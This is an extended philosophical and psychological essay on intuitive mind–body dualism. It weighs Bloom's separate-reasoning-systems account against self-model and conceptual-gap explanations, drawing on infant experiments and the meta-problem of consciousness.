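# Why People Are Intuitive Dualists: Separate Reasoning Systems or a Model of One's Own Mind

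## What intuitive dualism is and what an explanation of it must do

Intuitive dualism is the tacit tendency to judge as if the mind were distinct from the body, whatever a person believes on reflection. People speak of "my body" and even "my brain" as though these were things they owned. They easily follow a story in which a man wakes up as an insect and is still the same man, and every culture has some idea of life after death. The psychologist Paul Bloom collects such cases in the chapter *Therefore I Am* of *Descartes' Baby* (2004) and takes them to express an ordinary feeling that we occupy our bodies rather than are them.

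The tendency toward dualism can persist tacitly in people who reject the idea. Berent and Sansiveri (2025), in *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, had participants sort words quickly while the screen showed a pair of labels, such as "mind" with "airy" or "mind" with "solid". If two labels go together in someone's thinking, sorting should be quicker and more accurate. Participants did better when "body" was paired with "solid" and "mind" with "airy". In one experiment, 16 of about 60 participants had rejected both an afterlife and a separate mind on questionnaires. They showed the same pattern in their accuracy, though not in their speed on the mind words. In a preregistered replication with 80 people, the 28 who met the same criterion showed the pattern for "mind" in both accuracy and speed. The task measures associations between words, and English speakers may link minds with air partly because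 of how they talk. The results are therefore better evidence that some contrast between mind and body persists despite these people's explicit beliefs than evidence of what exactly they tacitly think.

Philosophical dualism is a claim about what exists, and it has two main forms. Substance dualists hold that there are two kinds of thing. In 1641, Descartes argued that because he could doubt that he had a body but not that he was thinking, the soul could exist without the body. He also thought that minds, unlike bodies, take up no space and cannot be divided. Property dualists hold that there is only one kind of thing, the living organism, but that it has some properties, such as the felt quality of a pain, in addition to its physical ones, so they need not expect anything to leave the body at death.

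People adopt or drop either doctrine for reasons. In a survey of professional philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers, 56% endorsed physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 27% rejected it. These figures don't measure how many of them have the dualist intuition. An intuition also doesn't have to be consistent in the way a doctrine does. Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn't "hard"—it's human psychology that makes it so!*, points out that the spirits of the dead supposedly have no bodies but are often thought to need food and drink. Bloom nevertheless thinks, in a passage that Barrett et al. (2021) quote, that people implicitly hold the kind of substance dualism that Plato and Descartes defended.

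### Problem intuitions

Philosophers of mind have studied a related set of intuitions about consciousness. A phenomenal state is a mental state that there is something it is like to be in, such as feeling pain or seeing red. The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to such states. Explaining how the brain learns, remembers or produces speech is "easy" by comparison, because we know that an answer would identify the mechanism responsible. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) uses the term "problem intuitions" for dispositions to judge that consciousness is special in ways that make it a problem, and sorts the central ones into four classes.

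*Explanatory* intuitions are intuitions that consciousness is hard to explain. Someone can learn which nerve cells fire when a hand touches a hot stove, and how the firing makes the hand pull back and the person cry out, and still ask why it hurts. The impression that facts about the brain leave experience unexplained is the explanatory gap. *Metaphysical* intuitions go further and are intuitions that consciousness is not physical. For example, someone may judge that pain is not the sort of thing that could be a pattern of firing cells. Chalmers regards these two classes as the most central.

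*Knowledge* intuitions are intuitions that there is something about consciousness that one can learn only by having it. The standard example, introduced by the philosopher Frank Jackson in 1982, is Mary, a scientist who knows everything about how colour vision works and how the brain encodes colour, but who has spent her whole life in a black and white room. When she walks out and sees a red rose, most people who hear the story say that she gains something new, namely what it is like to see red. But she already had all the physical facts, so it can seem that she gained something other than a physical fact.

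*Modal* intuitions concern what is possible or conceivable. A zombie, in the philosophers' sense, is an exact physical copy of a human being that behaves just as the original does but has no experience at all. Many people find they can imagine such a creature. A less extreme example is colour inversion. Two people both call tomatoes red and grass green, but one of them sees tomatoes the way the other sees grass. If either situation is possible, facts about bodies and behaviour do not determine the facts about experience.

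Philosophers have built arguments against physicalism on the last two classes. A psychological account has to explain why the premises of those arguments appeal to people, whether or not the arguments succeed.

### The separable self and the explanatory gap

An account of dualist thinking has to explain two different thoughts. One is that a self could leave or outlast its body, as when someone believes that their grandmother is now in heaven. The other is that brain processes do not explain experience, as when someone is baffled that nerve impulses should hurt.

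Most of the experimental work is about the self. People say, for example, that someone's thoughts about his wife could continue after his death. Berent's *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males* (2023) cites earlier studies in which people also said that a perfect duplicate of a body would keep its scar but not the original's knowledge and beliefs. Chalmers noted in 2018 that research on intuitive dualism had mostly addressed questions like these, with little work on consciousness as such. One exception he cites is a study by Gottlieb and Lombrozo, which asked people which phenomena would be hard for science to explain. People judged phenomena relatively hard if they involved subjective experience or a person's privileged access to her own mind. Berent has since presented Mary's case to lay participants.

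A person can have either of these thoughts without the other. Bloom observes that a dualist may believe that the soul dies with the body, and that someone who is not a dualist, and thinks the mind is information in the brain, may hope to survive death as a computer upload. Someone can also be certain that death is the end and still find it mysterious that brain tissue feels anything. So a good explanation of belief in ghosts does not by itself explain the explanatory gap.

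There may still be a connection. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, argues that people wonder how the brain produces the mind because they are already convinced that the two are distinct. He thinks that asking how the brain "gives rise to" experience assumes this, since a thing can only give rise to something other than itself. Fire gives rise to smoke, but H2O does not give rise to water. Chalmers disagrees. He thinks the question is just as pressing for someone who is agnostic about whether consciousness is physical, because it depends only on the fact that there is something it is like to be us. Even if Papineau is right, the conviction he describes is that *feelings* are distinct from brain states, which is a weaker claim than that a *person* could move out of her body. His proposal therefore does not by itself show that the afterlife findings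 bear on the explanatory gap.

### The meta-problem and topic-neutral explanation

The meta-problem is the problem of explaining why people think that consciousness poses a hard problem. It looks more tractable than the hard problem itself, and in one sense it is one of the easy problems, because it involves explaining behaviour. If brain mechanisms produce behaviour in general, then some mechanism produces the remark "I can't see how consciousness could be physical".

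It stays easy only if the explanation is given in *topic-neutral* terms, as Chalmers asks. Such an explanation doesn't mention consciousness or its near-synonyms, such as subjectivity, awareness and qualia (the felt qualities of experience). It can mention neurons, computations, internal representations, the reasons a system has for drawing a conclusion, and the evolutionary history of the mechanisms involved. The proposal that we find consciousness puzzling because it really has puzzling features and we notice them may be true, but it relies on consciousness, which nobody knows how to explain, and assumes something that some parties to the dispute deny.

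The intuitions also need to be stated in topic-neutral terms. If having a belief about the quality of pain already requires consciousness, as Chalmers thinks, then no topic-neutral explanation can fully account for that belief. But it can account for a judgement of the form "I have special first-person knowledge of X, and X is hard to explain in physical terms", while leaving open what X is, and Chalmers considers that enough.

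Even if a topic-neutral explanation is correct, consciousness could still have effects. We can explain why a person gave the answer 12 by describing the steps of her calculation without mentioning neurons, even though neurons carried out the calculation. Likewise, consciousness might carry out a process that the explanation describes only by its structure.

A good account should also explain how the mechanism came to exist, why some people report no such intuitions, and why some mental states baffle us more than others. My belief that Paris is in France does not strike me as a physical state when I think about it, but it does not baffle me as a toothache can. Any account that appeals to a feature shared by beliefs and pains will wrongly predict equal bafflement about both. This is the belief objection, which Chalmers raises against one proposal after another, including several he likes.

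### Two accounts

The first account draws on two capacities studied in developmental psychology. Folk physics is the everyday, early-developing capacity to predict how material objects behave. People expect objects to be solid, to hold together and to move when something touches them. Mindreading is the everyday capacity to attribute goals, beliefs and feelings to agents, as when we see someone reach for a cup and assume she wants coffee. Some psychologists hold that both capacities rest on core knowledge, a small set of early, specialised and perhaps innate systems. Part of their evidence is that newborn infants and newly hatched chicks have some expectations about objects.

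On the two-systems account, intuitive dualism is a byproduct of having separate systems for folk physics and mindreading. Folk physics predicts that a human hand, like other solid objects, will lie still until something pushes it, while mindreading explains the hand's movement by what its owner wants. Because these descriptions don't translate into each other, people come to think of a person as two things, a body that obeys the rules for objects and a mind that does not. Bloom, the account's main proponent, calls the result "common sense dualism" in *Natural-Born Dualists*. The account does not require introspection, and it applies to other people's minds as readily as to one's own.

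The self-model account starts from introspection. A self-model is a system's simplified internal representation of its own states. It is useful to any intelligent system because it helps the system keep track of what it is seeing or aiming at. A useful model leaves out nearly all the detail, including the physical machinery, a limitation known as introspective opacity. On this account, when people introspect, their self-model represents states with simple qualities and no visible mechanism, so they sincerely report having something that does not seem physical. Chalmers considers such models an obvious place to start on the meta-problem but nowhere near a complete solution, because people also model their own beliefs, so the explanation must depend on how the model represents pains and colours in particular.

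The separate-systems account treats dualism as an evolutionary byproduct rather than an adaptation, and the self-model account usually does too. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection favoured for what it did; a byproduct came along with something else, as the redness of blood came with the chemistry that carries oxygen. The two accounts disagree about what dualism came along with. On the first, it came with separate systems for understanding physical objects and people. Barrett et al. quote Bloom's description of dualism as an "evolutionary accident", and Bloom adds in *Is God an Accident?* that the two systems arose at different times, physical understanding being common to many species and social understanding a recent development. On the self-model account, selection favoured the model, and the impression of a non-physical mind follows from the model's simplifications. Nicholas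 Humphrey, by contrast, gives an adaptationist explanation, suggesting that the sense of having something special to preserve strengthens the drive to survive.

There are other explanations besides these two. Chudek, McNamara and colleagues (2013) contrast intuitive dualism with the possibility that people gradually learn to be dualists from a culture with a Cartesian tradition. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) traces the hard problem to a wish to be perfectly understood, which leads people to demand that an explanation convey what an experience feels like. Chalmers and Papineau both stress that several causes could operate together. For instance, the two-systems account might explain intuitions about ghosts, while the self-model account might explain intuitions about toothache.

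### Explaining an intuition and refuting it

Even if one of these accounts succeeds, that alone would not show that dualism is a mistake. Chalmers sets out the reasoning that it would as a debunking argument: there is an explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness; beliefs with such an explanation are not justified; so our beliefs about consciousness are not justified. The problem is with "independent", because an explanation can leave out something that helped cause the belief. A neuroscientist could explain my belief that there is a table in front of me by describing my brain, without mentioning tables, and the belief would be no less justified as long as a table caused those brain events. To undermine a belief, one must show that its subject matter plays no part in producing it, and a topic-neutral explanation shows only that the belief can be explained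 without mentioning that subject matter. Chalmers, who is not a physicalist, still admits to some discomfort, because if the structure of the process is enough to produce the intuitions, it begins to look like luck that they are true.

An intuition's strength does not establish its truth either. In discussing Descartes, Bloom points out that being able to imagine two things apart does not show that they are separable, just as imagining a vehicle faster than light does not show that one could exist. Papineau holds that the problem intuitions are false but that consciousness is real and physical, which he describes as the standard materialist position. Berent concludes from her experiments that intuitions about consciousness are no guide to its nature, and grants that experiments on laypeople's intuitions cannot reveal that nature.

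## The case that separate reasoning systems make people dualists

Bloom grants that children could simply learn to be dualists. They hear stories in which souls leave bodies, many of them get religious instruction, and they learn phrases like "my brain". Dreams of leaving the body could add to this, and so could the experience of a body that won't do what one wants. He finds this explanation plausible but defends a different one, on which babies already have the two ways of thinking that produce dualism. His argument has five steps:

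1. Infants have one system for reasoning about physical objects and another for reasoning about agents.
2. The two systems apply different rules.
3. A human being engages both systems, because a person is a solid object and also someone who wants things.
4. People therefore represent a human being as a body plus something else, a mind or soul.
5. Dualism is therefore a byproduct of the two systems and needs no adaptation of its own.

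Experiments on infants bear on the first three steps. The fourth is an inference, and it is the hardest to defend.

### Rules for objects and rules for agents

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. A baby who has watched the same event several times loses interest. If she then looks longer at one new event than at another, researchers usually infer that she found it more surprising. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, used this method to study how four-month-olds think about objects that go out of sight. The infants watched an object pass behind two narrow screens with a gap between them. In one version it crossed the gap in full view. In the other it went behind the first screen, nothing appeared in the gap, and an object that looked the same came out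 from behind the second screen. Infants who had seen the object cross the gap looked longer afterwards at a display of two objects, while those who had seen nothing in the gap looked longer at a display of one. The second group seem to have concluded that there were two objects, because a single object can't get from one place to another without passing through the space between.

Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, list continuity as one of three principles behind infants' expectations about objects, along with cohesion (an object moves as a connected whole) and contact (objects don't affect each other at a distance). This system lets infants track only about three objects at once, and they have no comparable system for liquids or piles of sand. Spelke and Kinzler think the same system is at work in adults, who can follow three or four moving items at a time, but only if the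 items hold together and move continuously. This matters for Bloom's account because a system that operates throughout life could keep producing dualist intuitions in people who have rejected dualism.

As evidence for the system that represents agents, Spelke and Kinzler cite experiments by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Six-month-olds watched a human arm reach repeatedly for one of two toys. When the toys changed places, the infants expected the arm to go for the same toy in its new position. They didn't expect this of a rod that made the same movements. Infants also expect agents to achieve their goals efficiently, and even newborns are sensitive to where a face is looking. But infants will also attribute goals to a faceless geometrical shape if it behaves in enough of the ways that animals do.

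These findings support the claim that infants reason about objects and agents differently, but they are far from showing that infants attribute anything like a soul. To pass Woodward's test, a baby has to connect a hand with a toy. By 12 months the connection seems to be with a kind of toy. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reports that infants who are used to seeing someone reach for a doll look longer when she reaches for a truck, but not when she reaches for another doll. An infant can use this connection to predict what the hand will do next without assuming that anything beyond the hand controls it.

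### Do five-month-olds think of people as material?

Kuhlmeier, Bloom and Wynn (2004), in *Do 5-month-old infants see humans as material objects?*, ran the two-screen experiment on five-month-olds, once with boxes and once with videos of a walking person. The infants showed the familiar pattern with boxes, but they looked equally long at one person and at two, whether or not they had seen anyone cross the gap. The researchers concluded that infants of this age don't readily view humans as material objects.

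In his essay, Bloom goes further and describes five-month-olds as "super-dualists" who see people as entirely immaterial and therefore exempt from solidity and gravity as well as continuity. But the experiment tested only continuity, and for people it found no difference in looking times, which could have many causes. *Do 5-month-old infants see humans as material objects?* advises caution about this result, but also notes that it fits well with Woodward's, since infants apply goals to people but not to rods, and continuity to boxes but not to people.

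Critics replied, in *Is an infant a people person?*, that with ten infants in each condition, finding no difference means little. The result for boxes was also uneven, with infants splitting nine to one over which display they looked at longer after continuous motion, but only six to four after discontinuous motion. The boxes also moved by themselves, which ordinary boxes don't do, so it isn't clear what the infants took them to be. The critics suggested that a walking person's moving arms and legs may have distracted the infants from following the path. They predicted that a robot with moving parts would produce the same result as a person.

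Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2006), in *Five-month-old infants know humans are solid, like inanimate objects*, tested a different rule, that one solid thing can't pass through another. Babies have often seen a person leave by one door and come back through another, so they have some reason not to be surprised by where people appear. But they have never seen a person pass through a wall. If infants don't think of people as material, a hand that goes through a wall should surprise them no more than a person who skipped the gap did.

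In this experiment 34 infants, aged five months on average, sat in front of a small stage. Sixteen of them watched a live human hand slide along a track from left to right, and the other 18 watched a toy train do the same. A low panel hid the middle of the track. Once the infants had got used to this, the experimenters put a wall in the middle of the stage, tall enough to show above the panel. The wall was either a short orange one that stopped before the track or a long green one that went right across it. The hand or train then appeared on the far side as before, so with the green wall in place it seemed to have gone straight through.

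Infants looked longer at the apparently impossible event in both cases. For the train, they looked for an average of 12.3 seconds with the green wall and 8.7 with the orange one. For the hand, the averages were 11.7 and 8.5. Thirteen of the 16 infants who saw the hand showed this pattern, as did 12 of the 18 who saw the train. This is good evidence that five-month-olds expect a hand to be solid, but weaker evidence for the claim by Saxe and colleagues that they expect this of hands and trains *equally*. Across all infants, looking times averaged 3.4 seconds longer with the green wall. The estimated difference in this effect between hand and train was only 0.4 seconds, but its 95% interval ran from about −4 to 5 seconds, so a substantial difference remains possible.

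Two explanations might reconcile the experiments, but each faces an objection. The first is that infants expect people to be solid but not to move continuously. Saxe and colleagues find this unpromising because the two rules are so closely related. An infant who thought that people could vanish and reappear could have seen the hand as doing just that, and would have had no reason to stare. The second is that the results differ because infants in the solidity experiment saw only a hand and forearm, while Kuhlmeier and colleagues showed a whole person. But most of the evidence that infants attribute goals to people, including Woodward's, also comes from hands and arms.

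Saxe and colleagues favor the explanation that infants do apply continuity to people but allow for unseen detours. That would explain why the infants weren't surprised to find a single person after an apparent jump. It doesn't explain why infants who had watched someone walk across the gap in plain view were no more surprised by two people than by one. The critics' suggestion about moving limbs would explain both results, and so would samples that were too small.

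Experts disagree about how to read this evidence. Spelke and Kinzler, writing after the solidity experiment, still say that principles like continuity don't govern infants' representations of agents, citing Kuhlmeier and colleagues. The more recent paper *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* includes solidity among the expectations that infants have of both agents and objects. On balance, the claim that babies see people as immaterial looks wrong, or at least much too strong.

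Bloom may not need it. A baby who took people to be wholly immaterial would leave out the body, and Bloom himself contrasts such babies with normal dualists, who appreciate that people have both a body and a mind. The third step of his argument requires that seeing a person engages both systems, and the solidity experiment is some of the best evidence that it does, even at five months. Bloom does lose a reason to think that the two systems work independently.

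### Body swapping

Among adults, the most vivid support for the account comes from fiction. In *Freaky Friday* a mother and daughter trade bodies, and in *All of Me* two people fight for control of one body. Audiences follow these plots easily, without having studied metaphysics. In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, Papineau is otherwise sceptical of Bloom's account but thinks it explains this ease very well.

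On this account, folk physics tracks a body by following it along a continuous path, and mindreading tracks a person by what she wants, believes and remembers. In real life both systems always pick out the same individual, so it doesn't matter which one we rely on. Each system can also handle a body-swapping story in its usual way. Folk physics follows the daughter's body, which stays at the breakfast table, while mindreading follows her beliefs and desires, which are now in her mother's body on the way to the office. The story would be much harder to follow if we had a single system that treated beliefs as states of a particular brain.

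In *Therefore I Am*, Bloom calls stories in which a person merely changes shape "only weak evidence" that people attribute souls, because a house also remains the same house through centuries of rebuilding. Stories in which two people swap bodies are better evidence, because two houses can't swap buildings and each remain the same house. It is hard to say what a story about a house swap like that would describe.

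Still, the stories show only that people identify a person by her psychology, not that they think her mind is immaterial. People can understand swapping the contents of two computers without believing in an immaterial computer. The ease with which people imagine body swaps is also evidence about the separable self, not the explanatory gap. Papineau doubts that Bloom's account explains the gap at all, because mindreading covers beliefs as well as feelings (the belief objection).

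### From two systems to two things

Even if every adult has one system for objects and another for agents, with different rules, it doesn't yet follow that people will take a human being to be two things. Sight and touch are also separate systems, and each detects properties that the other misses, such as colour and temperature, but someone who looks at a cup while picking it up takes it to be one cup that is blue and warm. Similarly, Spelke and Kinzler describe separate core knowledge systems for number and for the geometry of places, but someone who sees three cups in the corner of a room doesn't think that something other than the cups is three in number.

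Saxe and colleagues make a similar point about infants. In most versions of the core knowledge theory, separate mechanisms detect faces, agents and objects at the same time by responding to different features. A single moving thing can therefore count as a face, an agent and a solid object all at once. The categories would exclude each other only if "inhibitory connections" between the systems let activity in one suppress the other.

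There is even a good cue for combining the two descriptions of a person. We take the cup we see to be the cup we feel partly because they are in the same place at the same time. An agent and its body are also in the same place at the same time. Woodward's infants attributed a goal to an arm, which is the sort of thing that infants in the other experiment expected a wall to stop.

So the argument needs another premise between its third and fourth steps, and the most natural candidate is that the two systems' rules conflict. Sight and touch seldom disagree about a cup, but folk physics predicts that a hand needs a push to move, while mindreading predicts that it doesn't. The same thing can't both need a push and not need one, so perhaps people assign the two predictions to two different things.

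But there are simpler ways to deal with a conflict. A straight stick half under water looks bent and feels straight, and people who notice this decide that it only looks bent, not that there are two sticks. With a hand, the simple solution is to drop the rule that something must touch an object before it moves, and keep the other rules. Infants appear to do this. Saxe and colleagues cite evidence that infants don't apply the contact rule to people, and their own experiment indicates that infants still expect people to be solid.

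Children and adults can be flexible about these rules as well. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, adults and four-to-six-year-olds watched on-screen events that violated solidity, continuity or contact. After a small amount of this counterevidence, they could set the principle aside when predicting what would happen next. Events on a screen may not engage people's expectations as fully as real ones do. Still, if a few odd events can make someone relax a rule, a lifetime of watching people move by themselves should be enough to make her relax the rule about contact, without having to suppose that people have souls.

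Breaking the rules for objects doesn't make something seem mental, either. Shadows violate three of the principles that guide infants' reasoning about objects (Van de Walle, 1998), yet few people think shadows have minds. Infants seem to apply the rules for objects to shadows anyway. If their object system extends even to shadows, it would be odd if it didn't extend to people.

Another possible premise is *blocked integration*, the idea that something prevents the outputs of the two systems from combining into a single representation. Papineau attributes a strong version of this to Bloom, on which any given phenomenon activates one system or the other "but not both". This would keep mind and matter apart, but it contradicts the third step of the argument and doesn't fit what Bloom writes about ordinary life. Bloom thinks that we normally see the people we deal with as both bodies and souls,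 and that the two perspectives coexist comfortably. We can emphasise one at the expense of the other, as when disgust leads someone to see a group of people as mere bodies, but this is a shift of attention.

Papineau discusses a more precise version from a different debate, a proposal by the philosopher Andrew Melnyk. Someone who has heard of Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, but doesn't know they are the same man, has a mental file on each. When she finds out, she merges the files. Melnyk suggests that we can't do this for a feeling and a brain state, because the two concepts are in different parts of the brain, and that this leaves us with a sense that the feeling and the brain state can't be the same thing.

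Bloom could say something similar about mindreading and folk physics. This would improve his account, because a person with two unmerged files will treat them by default as files on two things. Before learning that Twain was Clemens, our reader would have counted them as two people. But Bloom would then have to explain why merging fails for minds and bodies when it succeeds for so much else. Papineau raises this problem for Melnyk. Our concepts of colours and textures presumably also depend on sensory areas of the brain, yet it isn't obvious that people resist the idea that oiliness is a kind of surface structure. Melnyk replies that they do resist it, but attribute their puzzlement to the sensation that oily things cause.

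Developmental psychologists' views on integration only partly support Bloom. In a recorded lecture, *A developmental perspective on brains, minds and machines*, Spelke (2016) agrees that the core systems operate with considerable independence in infancy. But she thinks that natural language later allows children to combine information from different systems, because words can refer to things in any domain and grammar combines words regardless of what they are about. She thinks one result is the concept of a person, which she dates to the second year of life. She adds that the information remains separate to some degree in adults, so there could still be a partial block on integration. If the block affects all the core systems, though, the problem of the three cups returns, and we still need to know what is special about minds.

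What mindreading leaves out doesn't supply the missing premise. When we explain an action by a desire, we don't mention what the desire weighs or where it is. But a system that has no information about weight or location doesn't represent desires as weightless and without a location, any more than touch represents cups as colourless. Berent and Sansiveri think that if dualism comes from core knowledge, people should regard bodies as bounded and solid, but they are less certain which properties people should ascribe to minds. People might just be less likely to associate minds with the properties of objects.

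To conclude that the mind is immaterial, people would have to treat a lack of information about its physical properties as information that it has no such properties. Perhaps they do, but having two reasoning systems doesn't guarantee that they will interpret an incomplete representation this way. The self-model account requires a similar assumption about introspection.

Bloom gets from two systems to two things in *Therefore I Am*, where he writes that having two stances lets us conceive of a body persisting without a soul and a soul without a body. This seems right, and it helps explain why even sceptics understand ghost stories. It explains less well why people feel that they *occupy* their bodies. I can conceive of a cup that I can see but not touch, like a hologram, and of one that I can touch but not see, because the room is dark. Yet I don't feel that my actual cup is a visible thing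 occupying a tangible one.

Bloom also recognises that experience could count against dualism. People move a finger without having to command it, and he thinks it reasonable to wonder whether years of this should persuade a child that she is her body. He answers that bodies often let us down. A foot falls asleep, a plate slips, and a baby howls because she can't yet crawl. This may well be part of the explanation, but it appeals to what having a body is like from the inside, and the two systems were supposed to make that appeal unnecessary.

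In the *Edge* essay he acknowledges that the early presence of both kinds of understanding "does not make children dualists", because children might have both and not view bodies and souls as separate. He describes the issue as far from settled. As evidence that children do see them as separate, he cites older children, who tend to say that a dead mouse still loves its mother and that the brain helps with sums but not with loving one's brother.

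If those findings hold up, they are evidence that children are dualists, but not that two separate reasoning systems made them dualists. A child could give the same answers because she had picked up dualism from stories, or because her model of her own mind leaves out how that mind works. Evidence for Bloom's explanation in particular would have to link dualism to the systems themselves, for instance by showing that people with weaker mindreading have weaker dualist intuitions.

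## Two-systems accounts aimed at consciousness itself

Bloom's account treats mindreading as a single system, so it gives no reason why a toothache should seem harder to explain than a belief. Other authors share his idea that dualism comes from thinking about one thing in two ways, but the ways of thinking they propose have more to do with feelings. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* describes this approach as placing the explanatory gap between our concepts of consciousness and our concepts of physical processes, rather than between consciousness and the processes themselves. If that is right, someone could know every fact about pain and the brain and still feel that something was missing, because of how she thinks about them.

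### Two ways of imagining

If a pain is identical to a certain brain state, one can't exist without the other, just as water can't exist without H2O. Yet people can easily imagine the pain without the brain state. The philosopher Saul Kripke challenged physicalists to explain why the connection looks accidental if it isn't. Nagel suggested an answer in a footnote to *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), thirty years before Bloom's book.

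When we imagine something *perceptually*, we put ourselves in a state like that of perceiving it. Picturing a brain scan, for example, is a little like seeing one. When we imagine something *sympathetically*, we put ourselves in a state that resembles the thing itself, so someone who imagines a toothache has something faintly like a toothache. We can imagine only mental states this way.

Suppose she tries to imagine the toothache without its brain state. She imagines the ache sympathetically and pictures a brain in which the relevant cells are quiet. These two acts of imagination are independent, so neither interferes with the other, and she seems to have imagined the ache on its own. But she could do this just as easily if the ache and the brain state were the same thing. Nagel concludes that the connection between them will therefore look accidental "even if it is necessary".

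The philosopher Christopher Hill developed this idea in 1997, and again with Brian McLaughlin in 1999. Doggett and Stoljar, in *Does Nagel's Footnote Eleven Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, read Hill and McLaughlin as accepting that we can combine the two kinds of imagining but denying that the result is a reliable guide to what is possible. Hill's reason is that we can combine almost anything with anything. You can picture the words on this page and sympathetically imagine that they are thinking about functionalism, but words can't think. Chalmers describes a broader version of the view, on which our concepts of feelings and of brains play independent roles in thought, with no strong inferential links between them. This would help to explain why zombies seem possible, and also why there seems to be an explanatory gap. However much you learn about nerve cells, you won't be able to infer from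 it that something hurts.

Doggett and Stoljar argue that no version of Nagel's idea works. They ask whether facts about imagination cancel the evidence against physicalism that we seem to get from imagining zombies. Showing that this evidence is cancelled is harder than explaining why people have the intuition, and one of their objections applies only to the harder task. We can imagine a perfect actor who behaves exactly like someone in pain but feels nothing, and most philosophers correctly conclude from this that pain isn't just behaviour. Imagining the actor seems to require the same combination that Hill distrusts, so if we always distrusted it, we would lose a good argument. But a psychological explanation of an intuition can allow that the same mechanism sometimes leads people to the truth.

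Another of their objections, which does matter here, is that imagining a zombie doesn't seem to require sympathetic imagination at all. You can imagine being blind by leaving out visual imagination, without picturing darkness. Similarly, you can imagine a zombie by picturing its body and brain and leaving out the feelings. I think Nagel's idea survives this objection in a simpler form. Picturing a brain at work never requires us to imagine a feeling, so the picture will seem complete without one.

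Doggett and Stoljar also point out that we can imagine a lemon by sight and by touch, and can easily vary how it feels while keeping how it looks. These ways of imagining seem as independent as Nagel's two, yet combining them doesn't generally mislead us. A defender of Nagel could reply that the look and the feel of a lemon really are different properties. That reply is harder to make about shape. We can picture a coin's roundness or imagine feeling it with a finger, and we take both to be the same property. So having two independent ways to imagine something doesn't prevent us from accepting that it is one thing. Perhaps we accept this for coins because we have often looked at round things while holding them, whereas hardly anyone has watched their own brain cells while in pain.

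Hill's further suggestion concerns what we imagine rather than how we imagine it. We can check some claims by looking or introspecting, and others only with theory and laboratory equipment. When we imagine a situation that mixes the two, such as water without H2O or heat without molecular motion, we often go wrong, and imagining pain without its brain state mixes them too. But Doggett and Stoljar report that they no longer have the impression that there could be heat without molecular motion. They credit Kripke's explanation that people who thought they were imagining heat were really imagining something that *feels* like heat. Once you notice the difference, the impression goes away. The same correction doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Hill's suggestion treats heat and pain alike, so it doesn't explain why the impression is easy to lose for heat but not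 for pain.

Papineau has a more general reason to doubt that independent concepts produce the gap. You can't work out from the physical facts alone that today is Tuesday, because "today" doesn't describe the day it refers to. Yet nobody who learns that today is Tuesday feels that something remains unexplained. In his reply to Chalmers, Papineau calls the conceptual gap a "highly implausible" explanation of the problem intuitions. Chalmers makes a similar point about the proposal that our concepts of feelings are like our concept of a kind of cactus, which we can recognise on sight without finding it mysterious. Independence may explain why people can so easily think of pain without thinking of the brain, but not why they resist the claim that pain is a brain state.

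### Files that won't merge and thoughts that resemble feelings

Melnyk suggests that we resist identifying a feeling with a brain state because we can't merge our mental files on the two. Papineau tests this explanation on colour as well as on oiliness. If Melnyk is right, we should be just as reluctant to accept that a tomato's redness is a reflectance profile, the proportion of light that its surface reflects at each wavelength. Melnyk again answers that we are reluctant, but that we attribute our reluctance to the experience.

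Melnyk's answer is better than it may look. Chalmers notes that vision presents colours as special qualities that don't reduce to the physical properties of objects, which is the kind of resistance to reduction Melnyk needs. He adds that people find it fairly easy to accept that objects don't have these qualities, but much harder to accept that their experiences don't have the qualities they seem to have. Melnyk could explain this difference by saying that we can attribute the puzzling part of redness to the mind instead of the tomato, but can't do the same with pain because we already place it in the mind.

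Another difficulty is that a person could keep both files instead of merging them, and copy every new piece of information from one to the other, as Papineau mentions. This would be less efficient, but she would still treat them as files about the same thing. So she might still be able to accept the identity even if her brain can't merge the files. Melnyk would have to show that copying fails too, or that people can sense that two files remain.

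Papineau's own proposal is closer to Nagel's, and Tartaglia cites him along with Hill and McLaughlin as having taken up the footnote. When you think about the experience of seeing red, you may well picture something red, but you probably don't when you think about activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex. So if someone claims that the experience is a certain pattern of activity in V4, the second half of the claim seems to leave out the experience, and you conclude that it must be about something else. Papineau calls this the *antipathetic fallacy*, and it is a fallacy because a thought doesn't need to contain or resemble the thing it is about. The proposal also has an answer to the belief objection, since thinking about someone's belief that Paris is in France doesn't usually give you a sample of anything.

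The philosopher Pär Sundström raises the main objection, using the claim that the experience of seeing red is John's most salient current experience. Here too, you may picture red when you read the first half but not the second, yet nobody finds the claim hard to believe. Chalmers makes the same point with "pain is my brother's least favourite state". He ranks this explanation of the problem intuitions among the least promising, and also calls it uncharitable, since philosophers usually avoid such mistakes easily.

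Papineau replies that in Sundström's example people may picture red on both sides, or on neither, and he asks for experiments. One experiment could test people who cannot form mental images. If Papineau is right, they should find it easier than others to accept that an experience is a brain state, at least while they aren't having that experience.

### The phenomenal stance

Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack proposed in 2006 that what Bloom calls mindreading is two capacities. In *The genuine problem of consciousness*, Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff describe them as stances, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat something as an agent whose behaviour depends on what it believes and wants, as a chess player does with an opponent. We take the *phenomenal stance* when we regard something as a conscious being with feelings, as we do when a friend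 is upset. The intentional stance helps us compete and cooperate, and the phenomenal stance has a special role in social bonding and moral thinking. We take the *physical stance* when we treat something as a mechanism.

This division lets the two-systems account answer the belief objection. Jack and colleagues observe that we easily combine the intentional and physical stances. We know that a computer is a machine, but we still talk about what it is "trying" to do when it fails to print. Combining the phenomenal and physical stances seems harder. If so, people should find it harder to see how a machine or a brain could feel pain than how it could have a belief, a pattern Bloom's version fails to predict.

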